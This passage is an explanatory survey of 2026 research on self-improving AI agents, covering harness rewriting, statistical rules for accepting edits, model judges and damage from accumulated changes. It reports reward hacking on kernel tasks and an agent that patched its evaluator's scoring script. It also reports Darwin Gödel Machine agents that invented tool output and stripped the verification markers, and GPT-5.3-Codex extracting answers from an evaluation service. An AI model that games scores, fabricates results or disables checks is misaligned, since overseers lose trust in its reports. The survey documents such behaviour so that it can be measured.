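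Some of the seven accepted rewrites may also have been accepted by luck. A rewrite replaced the best agent if its grade was higher by any amount, and the average accepted gain was about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues treat shortfalls of 0.004 to 0.007 among the rejected rewrites as noise. They warn that one false acceptance can misdirect the rest of the search, since every later proposal builds on it.

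In the main run, an unchanged AIDE_human wrote all 99 proposals, so one agent repeatedly improved another. Srikanth and colleagues still call this loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

### What the rewrites changed

AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tries descends from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five strategies, such as a cautious edit, an aggressive rewrite or a combination of several solutions. It usually chooses between them with UCB1, a standard rule for balancing options that have done well against options that have had few trials. In its usual form, the rule picks the strategy *j* with the highest value of

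$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where *x̄*ⱼ is the strategy's average score, *n*ⱼ the number of times the agent has tried it, and *n* the total number of trials. Suppose that after 40 trials one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 20 attempts and another 0.60 over 4. Their values are 1.31 and 1.96, so the agent tries the second, about which it knows less.

On 30% of steps, AIDE₈₅ instead picks a strategy at random, favoring those with the best single results. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution found so far and continues it with a different strategy. This lets the agent change direction without losing its best work if the leading approach has stalled.

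The second major change is to memory, where AIDE₈₅ replaces AIDE₀'s ever-growing history with a short summary of recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have failed with errors, it also includes up to three of the most recent recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically one-seventh the size of AIDE₀'s on one benchmark and about one-fiftieth the size on two others. Under a fixed budget, the money saved can pay for more attempts.

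Some accepted changes did nothing useful. AIDE₈₅ has a rule meant to keep it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed a choice. They do not know which parts of the agent produce its gains and which are left over from earlier steps.

On one task, a fault in the private scoring script caused every test case to fail if any single case did. AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but the evaluator was evidently not fully isolated from the agent, and a dishonest agent could have done something worse with the same access. Part of the rise in the grade may come from this patch, much as Yang and colleagues' C++ agent gained by no longer breaking its tests.

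The rejected proposals include many standard search methods. One kept several separate populations of solutions and occasionally exchanged members between them, which lowered the grade by 0.021. Another had a model judge solutions in pairs, which lowered it by 0.090. Proposals to let several solutions vote also failed. According to the outer agent's analyses, the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search.

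### Whether AIDE²'s gains carry over

The grade served to select agents, so it can't show by itself that they improved at research in general. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions and FML-Bench of research tasks in realistic codebases. On WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the selection tasks. Higher scores are better, and the figure after ± is one standard error:

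| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE_human | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ did better than AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. Within each benchmark, both agents had the same model and limits, so the kept changes account for the difference. The improvement is an assimilated gain in every respect except that another agent wrote the changes.

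The lead over AIDE_human is less general. It is large on ALE-Bench, but AIDE_human did no better there than the stripped-down AIDE₀, so it was not hard to beat. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. The weather result is striking but rests on one task with three runs per agent. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in every run, while AIDE₀ and AIDE_human each came close to it in at most one of three runs.

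Most of the transferable gain came by step 47. The two rewrites accepted after that raised the selection grade further, but AIDE₈₅ is clearly better than AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench.

The new harness also helped models that had not been part of the run. With $20 per attempt on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in AIDE₈₅, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in AIDE₀. AIDE₀ tended to exceed the model's context limit at this budget, so some of the advantage may come from fixing that one fault. On MLE-Bench, the new harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's results.

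### A fall in reward hacking

A loop that selects agents by score might favor agents that are good at inflating scores. Srikanth and colleagues looked for this by having agents write *kernels*, small programs that carry out heavy calculations on AI chips. The selection tasks included no kernel writing. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then used the kernel to train a complete model. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but then lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

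Over the run, the rate fell from 55% (about 21 of 38 cases) for AIDE₀ to 39% (about 15) for AIDE₄₇ and 32% (about 12) for AIDE₈₅. AIDE_human's rate was also 39%. The fall from 21 to 12 cases is reasonably good evidence of a change, but the three-case difference between AIDE₈₅ and AIDE_human could easily be chance.

The measure can count a kernel as hacking even if the agent did not intend to cheat, because an honest kernel can also perform worse than expected on a real workload. A kernel counts as hacking only if it shows a speedup in isolation, so an agent that found fewer speedups of any kind would also have a lower rate.

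Still, a fall is to be expected, because selection on private data favors agents whose solutions hold up where they cannot see the score. AIDE₈₅ also reminds the model, in every prompt that asks for code, that the result will depend on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the fall. The fall is encouraging evidence about a loop with a private grade, but it does not carry over to loops that let agents see the score used to select them.

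### The ignition test

The main run did not show whether an agent that AIDE² had discovered would be better at rewriting agents. There was some reason to expect this, because one of the three kinds of selection task was harness engineering. In the ignition test, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE_human each drove three 50-step runs from the same starting agent.

The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with AIDE_human. AIDE₄₇ came close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for AIDE_human. If this difference were reliable, it would halve the number of steps a run needs, but Srikanth and colleagues do not claim a speedup from three runs per group and call the test inconclusive.

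Both averages are also close to the 0.778 that the main run had already reached. Perhaps further changes to the harness could do little to raise scores on these tasks, in which case even a much better improver would have scored about the same. The two averages might have differed more if the starting agent had had more obvious weaknesses.

The test does show that an agent produced by the loop can do the rewriting and still produce accepted improvements, with no obvious loss compared with a system that took engineers two years. This is only one round of recursion, because AIDE₄₇ did not change again during its 50 steps.

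### A revised improver against the original

MetaRSI-v1 provides the clearest evidence so far that a system can improve its own improver. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied it to an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The improver has one procedure that writes training examples based on the agent's own attempts, one that edits the harness, and one that trains an adapter for the model.

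A scheduler decides which procedure to run next and can have each procedure's instructions rewritten. A *term* is one full budget of this work, and it ends with the release of an improved agent. After each term, another component edits the scheduler's instructions, for example on when to stop or when training is worthwhile. The same Qwen model fills every role, so the ideas don't come from a stronger model. No component can edit the final tests or the rules for releasing an agent.

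In the first term, the agent's average score rose from 40.0% to 50.9% on four benchmarks covering command-line work, software repair, hard science questions and competition mathematics. A version that ran the same three procedures in a fixed order gained 7.3 points instead of 10.9, so scheduling accounted for about a third of the gain.

Tan and colleagues then ran the second term with both the original improver and the revised one, using the same improved agent as the starting point, the same budget and the same final tests. Averaged over five runs each, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

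This result meets Dong and colleagues' standard for recursion, since the revised improver beat a frozen copy of the old one. It is also easier to interpret than AIDE²'s ignition test, because it compares the improver with its own predecessor rather than with a separate system built by engineers. The result covers only one system under one budget. Tan and colleagues accounted for the cost of revising the improver separately, so the comparison does not show whether that money would have been better spent on further ordinary improvement.

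The revised improver also kept more of its own changes. One term after accepting edits to its procedures' instructions, it was still using 68% of them, compared with 38% on the path without revisions to the scheduler. Its choices of what to run next produced 8.2% less gain than the best sequence in hindsight, compared with 16.5% less on the other path. These figures are consistent with the idea that an improver must assimilate its gains before they can help it, but they do not show that keeping the edits caused the better results.

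In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) tested the same claim more cheaply. Their agent edits its own code using records of its earlier editing sessions, without seeing a benchmark score, and each new version carries out the next session. They ran two parallel lines of descent for ten generations, at a total cost of about $4 with one model family and $6.50 with another. In a second condition, the original agent made all the edits.

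On 120 software repairs, the agents from the changing improver averaged 76.2% with GPT-5.6 models, and those from the fixed improver averaged 74.6%. With DeepSeek models, the averages were 86.7% and 83.8%. The differences amount to four and seven extra repairs in 240 attempts. Both favor the changing improver but are small enough to be luck.

With GPT-5.6, the edits in early generations mostly added basic tools for viewing and changing files. From about the sixth generation, the edits shifted to tools for searching and filtering the agent's records of its own past sessions. These tools help an agent that spends its time studying those records, but should matter less when it repairs someone else's software. An improver can therefore get better at its own job with little change in its score on a benchmark of ordinary tasks.

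### Gains that shrink from term to term

Tan and colleagues continued both versions of MetaRSI-v1 for five terms, with a fresh budget each time. One version kept revising its scheduler and the other did not:

| Gain in average score, in points | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Terms 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
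| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The version with revisions gained more in total, and its lead grew every term. But its gains shrank too. Three steps lead from term 2 to term 5, so the average ratio of each gain to the one before is

$$r_{\text{with}} = \left(\frac{1.4}{7.2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.58 \qquad r_{\text{without}} = \left(\frac{0.7}{4.9}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.52$$

Both ratios are far below 1, the level at which gains would stop shrinking. If they held in later terms, the totals would level off at about 28 and 21.5 points. Revising the scheduler made the second step much larger and slowed the decline a little.

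The tests' maximum scores explain only part of this slowdown. After four terms, the version with revisions still had about 35 points to gain on average. It gained 15% of the remaining points in term 2 but only 4% in term 5. An average can hide a benchmark that is close to its maximum, and the science questions had just 16 points left after the first term, but the fall is too steep for that to explain all of it.

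Tan and colleagues expect such a decline in any loop that receives no new information. They think the three procedures rearrange and strengthen abilities the model already has, and that a model cannot write correct lessons about what it does not know. They conclude that lasting progress needs outside input, such as documents, measurements or expert advice. The shrinking gains are consistent with this, but would look the same if the system had fixed its easiest problems first. Giving one copy of the system fresh documents at term 4, and another copy nothing, would help distinguish the two explanations.

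Stronger models showed the same pattern. The researchers ran three terms on six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with changes only to the harness. Average scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The second gain was about 0.38 times the first, and the third about 0.43 times the second. These models had less room to improve, but their gains also fell as a share of the points remaining, from 37% to 22% and then 12%.

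The table brings together the claims that each run tested:

| Run | Length | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 2 days | A fixed agent can keep improving a training program | About 20 useful edits in 700 attempts, and 11% less training time on a larger model |
| nanoGPT speedrun | 2 weeks, with about 100 human interventions | Agents can beat a human record | 2,930 steps against 2,990, using methods that people had published |
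| AIDE², main run | 8 days | A fixed improver can repeatedly improve a research agent | 7 accepted rewrites in 99 proposals, and a grade of 0.778, up from 0.703 |
| AIDE², held-out tests | After the main run | The gains carry over to new tasks | Better than the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and clearly better than the human-engineered agent on one |
| AIDE², ignition test | Six runs of 50 steps | A discovered agent is a better improver than the human-engineered one | 0.780 against 0.782, inconclusive |
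| SelfSearch | 10 generations | A changing improver beats a fixed one | Ahead by 1.6 and 2.9 points, possibly by chance |
| MetaRSI-v1, second term | One term for each improver | A revised improver beats the original | Gains of 7.2 against 4.9 points |
| MetaRSI-v1, all terms | Five terms | Gains grow from one term to the next | Gains shrank, with average ratios of 0.58 and 0.52 |

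## Why agents misjudge their own changes

The company's coding agent can test an edit, see its score rise and keep the edit, yet be no better at fixing bugs. The rise may have been luck, or the score may measure something other than the quality of the repair. For some work, such as designing a new feature, there may be no quick, inexpensive way to score the result. These causes need separate treatment because a statistical test that filters out luck will still approve, with high confidence, an edit that exploits a flawed score.

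### Selection by luck

Suppose an agent grades 99 edits, as many as AIDE² proposed in its main run, and none of them has any effect. The grades still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around the agent's true grade. The average edit appears to gain nothing, but the largest of 99 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

$$\text{apparent gain of the best edit} \approx 2.5 \times 0.01 = 0.025$$

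Anyone who picks the option with the best noisy estimate will, on average, find it worse than estimated. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

An agent that decides on edits one at a time will keep several useless ones along the way. If it accepts every edit whose grade beats the best so far, the first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting agent's grade, which is just as noisy. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier grades, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

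$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The log would show about four improvements in a row, none of them real.

A false acceptance also makes the agent more likely to reject later improvements. Suppose the agent's true grade is 0.600, but a useless edit has scored 0.625 by luck and is now the version to beat. The next edit is a real improvement, with a true grade of 0.610. It has a 7% chance of being accepted against 0.625, compared with 84% if the recorded score were an accurate 0.600.

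Regrading the current version before each comparison removes this barrier, but it also gives every useless edit about a 50% chance of being accepted. If the agent accepts a slightly harmful edit, later edits build on the damage and are guided by records of the damaged agent's failures.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often such errors happen. Small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The software tested every edit on the same 40 problems and kept it if the score rose. In an experiment with no large gain to find, this rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 new problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no improvement.

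Needless edits are not always harmful: the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run, but the largest lost none. Each model had only three runs, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger agents. The cause probably does carry over, because any agent that keeps reusing a small, noisy test can misjudge its changes in the same way.

### Rules for accepting a change

Under stricter rules, the old and edited agents attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which agent is better, so the rules count only *wins* (tasks that only the edited agent solves) and *losses* (tasks that only the old agent solves). If the edit is useless, a win and a loss are equally likely.

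PACE, the rule that ZayxShawn proposes, treats these outcomes as bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss, and accepts the edit if the stake ever reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. For a useless edit the bets are fair, so by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

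This limit holds no matter how often the agent checks the result, so the agent can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

In the experiment without a large gain, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. In another, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction for the agent to remove. PACE accepted only that correction and used about 18% fewer test problems than the simple rule. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test, not from PACE's particular method. When the planted instruction did less harm, PACE's caution led to a smaller gain, 14 points compared with 18 for the simple rule.

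Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, focus on edits that break what already works. An edit that repairs ten bugs and breaks nine raises the average score, so a rule that looks only at the average accepts it. SAGE counts each loss as heavily as λ wins. With *w* wins and ℓ losses, it requires

$$w - \lambda \ell > 0$$

The share of wins must also exceed λ/(1 + λ) by more than chance would explain, according to an exact binomial test. With λ = 1, five wins and three losses fail the test, while eight wins and no losses pass. With λ = 2, even ten wins and one loss fail at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.075). Finally, SAGE caps the share of previously solved tasks that the edit may break.

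The researchers compared SAGE with the simple rule in 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Under the simple rule, accepted edits broke between 2% and 46% of the tasks the agent had been solving. SAGE lowered this share in 19 combinations and tied in one, and its final scores averaged 8.7 points higher. Paired comparison without the significance test brought 6.2 of those points, so checking for lost tasks contributed more than testing whether gains were due to luck. The edits may not have caused some of the losses, since an agent can fail a task it solved before even if nothing has changed.

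PACE and SAGE limit the chance of accepting a useless edit in each comparison, but not over a whole run. With a 5% limit per comparison, testing 99 useless edits would still produce up to five false acceptances on average. Reusing the same tasks weakens the per-comparison limit, because the improver adapts its proposals to those tasks.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, offer a limit for the whole run. The improver first picks a candidate using practice data. The software then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on fresh data. Each confirmation test uses up part of a total error allowance δ, and test number *k* may use

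$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With δ = 5%, the first three tests run at levels of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. The chance that the run ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is therefore at most 5%, as long as the fresh data represent the real work and the scoring stays the same.

When the researchers applied the method to training an image classifier, testing on fresh data revealed a false gain. In the first round, the selected version gained 11.7 points on practice images and 11.9 on fresh ones, so the software accepted it. In the second round, the best of three candidates gained 0.43 points on practice images. On 25,000 fresh draws, it had 401 wins and 405 losses against the earlier version, so the software kept the earlier one.

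The guarantee can require many more evaluations. In another experiment, the system chose settings for a program that calculates integrals. A rule based only on a quick screening accepted at least one change with no real benefit in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such error and raised final success from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change also made no errors, needed fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine and reached slightly higher final success, so the whole-run guarantee brought no extra benefit in this experiment.

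Later tests also become harder to pass. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a weak but real improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, and a 5% chance at the stricter level set for the tenth test. Suppose one of the company's edits wins on 8% of bugs and loses on 4%. By a standard approximation, the company would need about 580 fresh bugs for an 80% chance of confirming that 4-point gain on the first test, and about 1,280 on the tenth, but it handles only 40 bugs a day. It could run a quick paired test each night and save the fresh bugs for an occasional confirmation of all the edits together.

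An agent in use poses a further problem because an accepted edit can change which situations the agent meets next. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a test with a shared error budget and adds a safety margin to account for this shift. Each decision produces a *certificate*, which records the evidence and how much of the budget the decision used. The method combines published guarantees, but Sengupta does not prove that they still hold when combined. The method may also keep rejecting edits indefinitely. Sengupta left the test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so the reported coding improvements are not evidence of how well it works.

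### When the score rewards the wrong thing

No acceptance rule can correct for a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose an edit makes the company's agent hide error messages instead of fixing their causes, and the tests check only that no error appears. The edited agent might score better than the old one on ten bugs and worse on none. A statistical rule would accept that edit sooner than most real improvements.

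A famous case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It invented rules of thumb and gave each one a number for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that one invented rule climbed almost to the highest possible worth without discovering anything, because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery.

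Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine produced text that looked like the output of a testing tool they had never run, then treated the invented results as evidence that their code worked. The researchers asked the system to reduce this behavior and scored it using markers that the software added to records of real tool use. One agent reached a top score by removing the markers, which disabled the check but did not stop the agent from inventing results.

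*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on this research, argues that the system's gains on coding tasks remain credible because verification took place outside the self-improvement loop. This is a fair reading of the rise in SWE-bench scores, since the agents could not edit the benchmark's scoring. But in the experiment on invented results, the score depended on code that the agents could change.

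In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues had a language model audit every run for cheating. It flagged 5 of 117 runs, although nobody had asked the agents to cheat. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex found a way to extract correct answers from the evaluation service. None of the attempts raised a final score, because the software blocked access to the final tasks. In three of the flagged runs, GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower than in its other two tries at the same task. Cheating may have replaced useful work, or the agent may have cheated because the work was going badly.

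The researchers checked the auditor on eight runs that lacked the access key needed for an honest solution. Agents broke the rules in seven of them, and the auditor's verdict matched a human's every time. Models nearly always refused when the researchers directly asked them to look for weaknesses in the evaluation. A refusal to cheat on request is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it can't succeed honestly.

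The Meta-Agent Challenge keeps the feedback an agent sees separate from the score that counts. AIDE² also did this, and its agents did less reward hacking as the run went on, though the cause is uncertain. Separation helps because an agent that memorizes practice answers, or exploits a quirk of the practice score, gains nothing on hidden tasks. And if the practice score keeps rising while the hidden score does not, the agent is probably overfitting or cheating.

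Keeping the practice and hidden scores separate can't reveal a flaw that both share. If the practice tests and the hidden tests both check only for error messages, an agent can raise both scores by hiding the messages. Separating the scores also does nothing about faults in the hidden score itself, such as the one in AIDE²'s private scoring script.

Hidden tasks also become less reliable as a test the more they are used. Each decision to keep or reject an edit based on their results reveals a little about them, so over many rounds the agent can overfit to tasks it has never seen.

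### Work without a cheap score

Most self-improvement research avoids work that is hard to score. Tan and colleagues, who built MetaRSI-v1, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, a list of exact answers or a numerical objective. Most systems that reported results in science were in this group because they used questions with known answers.

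The researchers also counted 55 closed improvement loops in 22 fields. They sorted the fields by how one checks practical work in them, as opposed to exam answers:

| How one checks practical work | Examples of fields | Loops found |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests or exact answers, simulation, or reproduction of a known result | Software, circuit design, machine-learning research | 53 |
| Physical procedures with instruments | Laboratory chemistry, robotic manipulation | 1 |
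| Expert judgment without an agreed answer | Law, history, policy | 1 |

The loop in the middle row was in robotic manipulation, and the one in the last row was in law, where a system learned to classify criminal charges. This narrow task is closer to a quiz than to arguing a case, so it is hardly an exception. The census had grown from 22 loops to 55 in August 2026, but none of the 33 additions came from a field in the lower two rows. Eight fields had no loop.

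Tan and colleagues argue that the missing fields can't be explained simply by models knowing too little about them. On exam-style questions in five of these fields (economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy), models score between 68% and 81%, which is comparable to their scores in fields where loops have worked. Across the 17 fields with suitable data, those where work is harder to check had fewer loops, even after the researchers adjusted for exam scores (partial correlation −0.67). When they instead adjusted for how hard the work is to check, the link between exam scores and loops was weaker and could be chance (0.45).

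However, exam scores overstate what models can do in practice. On six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on recall. In the five fields, models may therefore lack important skills as well as a quick, inexpensive way to score their work. The census also counts only what researchers chose to build and publish. It shows that they have rarely closed a loop where checking is slow or expensive, but not that such loops would fail.

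### Language models as judges

A language model can grade a report or a research plan in minutes, so it is an obvious substitute when no score is available. But its mistakes can do lasting damage if the agent learns from its verdicts. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that a wrong verdict both selects the worse answer and corrupts the experience the agent keeps for later tasks.

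In October 2026, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tested how far a model can get with itself as the judge. In their method, called MASS, the model Qwen3.6-27B does the work, judges it and revises the way of working. Each cycle has two stages:

1. The model writes a plan for a team of its own copies, which sets out their roles, the order of their work and what each one hands back. The team carries out the plan, and the model compares the result with the best so far and rewrites the plan.
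2. The model carries out the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks its own results. It then trains on the records of the top 15, without the plan in the prompt, so that it learns to organize such teams unprompted.

The trained model starts the next cycle in all three roles. The training data came from eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

The researchers evaluated the result with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose verdicts did not influence the training. On three tasks outside the model's training, these judges preferred its work to the original model's in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two, excluding ties. The model's own verdicts agreed with the judges' 73% of the time at first and 93% after two cycles, although none of its training examples were about judging.

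The model also seems to have become better at improving plans. When the original model carried out both sets of plans, the once-trained model's plans won 64% of comparisons against the original's. This tests an improver against its frozen predecessor, so it is some evidence of recursion. However, eight of the twelve tasks had also supplied training data, and models again judged the comparisons.

The outside judges preferred MASS's work, which is evidence that MASS did not merely learn to satisfy its own judge. But all the judges are language models, and they may share preferences that have little to do with quality, such as liking long reports.

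Lee and colleagues checked whether length explained the outside judges' preference for work by teams. This work took about 2.4 times as many tokens as work by single agents, and the judges preferred it in 85% of comparisons. Among ten pairs of similar length, they still preferred it 80% of the time. Length alone does not seem to explain the preference, but ten pairs are few, and the judges could share other preferences. The model's 93% agreement with two stronger models shows that it judges much as they do, but doesn't show that any of them is right.

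Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. On MLR-Bench, which covers open-ended research in machine learning, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, it rose from about 29% to 32%, not much more than the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is scored by automatic tests, it fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which could be due to chance. MASS trained on research rather than command-line work, so the last result neither supports nor refutes the judges' assessments.

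In another experiment, the researchers replaced only the judge, using GPT-5.5 instead of the original model. This sped up the search for good plans, but by less than replacing both the judge and the model that rewrote the plans. They conclude that rewriting, rather than judging, can limit how fast the system improves. But GPT-5.5 was also one of the two outside judges, so the experiment measures how quickly the system finds plans that models prefer, not whether better judgment would have led to better research.

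*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution* provides such a check. Its system improves its way of judging and its harness together, without changing the model's weights. On six open-ended benchmarks, its answers won an average of 59% of comparisons against direct answers from the smaller of two models and 57% against those from the larger. On three other benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. This second gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it came on different tasks from those that needed judges.

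Model judges thus provide a score where there was none, but its accuracy is unknown, and a version can score well through luck or by exploiting the judge. Human experts could estimate that accuracy by grading a random sample of results without knowing which version produced them. Some tasks also have outcomes that can be measured later. One of the MASS test tasks is to develop a stock-trading strategy and test it on past prices. The strategy's returns over the following year would provide a score unaffected by any judge's preferences, but an agent that edits itself every night would have to wait a year for a single noisy number.

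## How accumulated changes can damage an agent

An edit that passes a fair test, and not by luck, can still do harm later. The test measures only how the edit works in the agent at the time. A month later the agent may contain thirty more edits and face different bugs, and nobody has tested the old edit under those conditions.

### Two edits that clash

Suppose the company's agent fixes 50% of its practice bugs. Its improver writes two edits and tests each on a separate copy of the agent. Edit A tells the agent to run the project's full test suite before submitting a repair, which catches careless mistakes and raises the score to 54%. Edit B stops any command that runs for more than a minute. This keeps the agent from using up its budget on programs that hang and raises the score to 53%. Both edits pass, so the improver keeps both.

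But the complete test suite takes five minutes. With both edits in place, the harness stops it every time, and the agent keeps starting it again until the budget runs out. The score falls to 47%. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gives a formula for the interaction between two changes:

$$I = (S_{AB} - S_0) - [(S_A - S_0) + (S_B - S_0)]$$

*S*₀ is the score with neither edit, *S*_A and *S*_B are the scores with only edit A and only edit B, and *S*_AB is the score with both. *I* is zero if the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains. Here *I* is (47 − 50) − (4 + 3) = −10 points.

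An improver that tested edit B on an agent already containing edit A would have seen the score drop from 54% to 47% and rejected B. Testing edits in sequence prevents many clashes, but it takes longer, and it would catch this clash only if some practice bugs came from projects with slow tests. *HarnessCompass* (2026) compromises by improving two groups of harness parts separately, then merging the results and dropping edits that conflict with or duplicate others.

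Measured clashes tend to be milder than this invented one. *Beneath the Surface* reports interactions of −6.3 and −6.6 points for two harnesses that Hyperagents improved, and of 0.0 and +2.1 points for two from another improver. Six of eight improved harnesses did better whole than with either of their two main components alone, and the other two fell short by at most 1.8 points.

Engineers also get mixed results when they combine components by hand. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a small model's average score on question answering fell from 0.233 with tools alone to 0.177 with four more components. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full set of components raised a coding agent's score from 42.9 to 50.3, more than any single component did. Both results would have been hard to predict from the separate parts, so the combination needs its own test.

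### Forgetting, outdated rules and false lessons

An agent *forgets* when learning something new makes it lose an ability. New training can overwrite weights that an old skill depends on. A change to the harness can also disable a skill without deleting anything, for example if a new hook breaks the tool that the skill uses.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *SEAGym* by repeatedly retesting an agent on its old practice tasks. The improver came from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) and could edit nearly the whole harness. It made five passes over 80 command-line tasks and hard exam questions, updating the harness after every 20. The original agent solved 34 of the 80 tasks. The final one solved 43, including 13 that the original had failed, but it failed 4 that the original had solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

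After the fourth pass, however, the agent solved only 6 tasks. An edit had broken the code that assembles messages for the model, and many attempts ended in errors. The fifth pass repaired the fault, but if the run had stopped after the fourth, the company would have been left with a nearly useless agent. In a second run, which used only exam questions, the agent solved 47% of held-out tasks after the third pass and none after the fifth.

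Zheng and colleagues also varied how many tasks the improver studied before each update:

| Tasks per update | Updates made | Held-out tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 38.2% → 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% → 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8% → 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8% → 25.5% |

The same agent's starting scores differ by up to 3.6 points, so the small gain in the third row could be noise. The two large losses are harder to explain that way. Five updates did about as much damage as 39, so the damage does not depend only on how many edits an agent accumulates. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an improver reading 80 records examines each too superficially, while one reading 10 has too little evidence and more chances to break something.

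A rule can also become harmful because the world has changed. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* tests this with EvoPathBench, a set of 1,800 series of simulated trading episodes, with five chances to learn in each series. In one type of series, a market pattern holds for three episodes and then changes for the last two. The researchers measured how each agent's performance under the new pattern changed after it had seen examples, then subtracted the change in an agent that never updated itself. None of nine methods showed a statistically reliable improvement. Two contrary episodes after three supporting ones are weak evidence against the old rule, so some reluctance to drop it is reasonable. The method with the largest estimated improvement wrote a rule after every episode, and it did worse than the unchanging agent on ordinary new tasks.

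EvoPathBench also shows why a count of forgotten tasks can mislead. The agent that never updated itself scored lower on a retest in 23.6% of cases, through variation alone. With a skill-writing method called SkillOpt, the agent scored lower slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its average loss in those cases was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent that never updated itself.

Lessons can be false from the start. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, built RSE-Bench to measure what ordinary disorder does to an agent's learning. Nobody attacks the agent, and every task remains solvable. They combined three learning methods with two models and tested the resulting skills on clean held-out tasks from six benchmarks. Learning from clean experience raised scores by 4.8 points on average. With noise, much less of that gain remained:

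| What the noise affected during learning | Example | Share of the clean gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Irrelevant background or unhelpful hints | 42.1% |
| The link between attempts and results | A result filed under a different attempt | 35.5% |
| The record of the attempt | About a quarter of the text missing | 34.4% |
| The material the agent searches | Outdated or nearly identical files | 25.5% |

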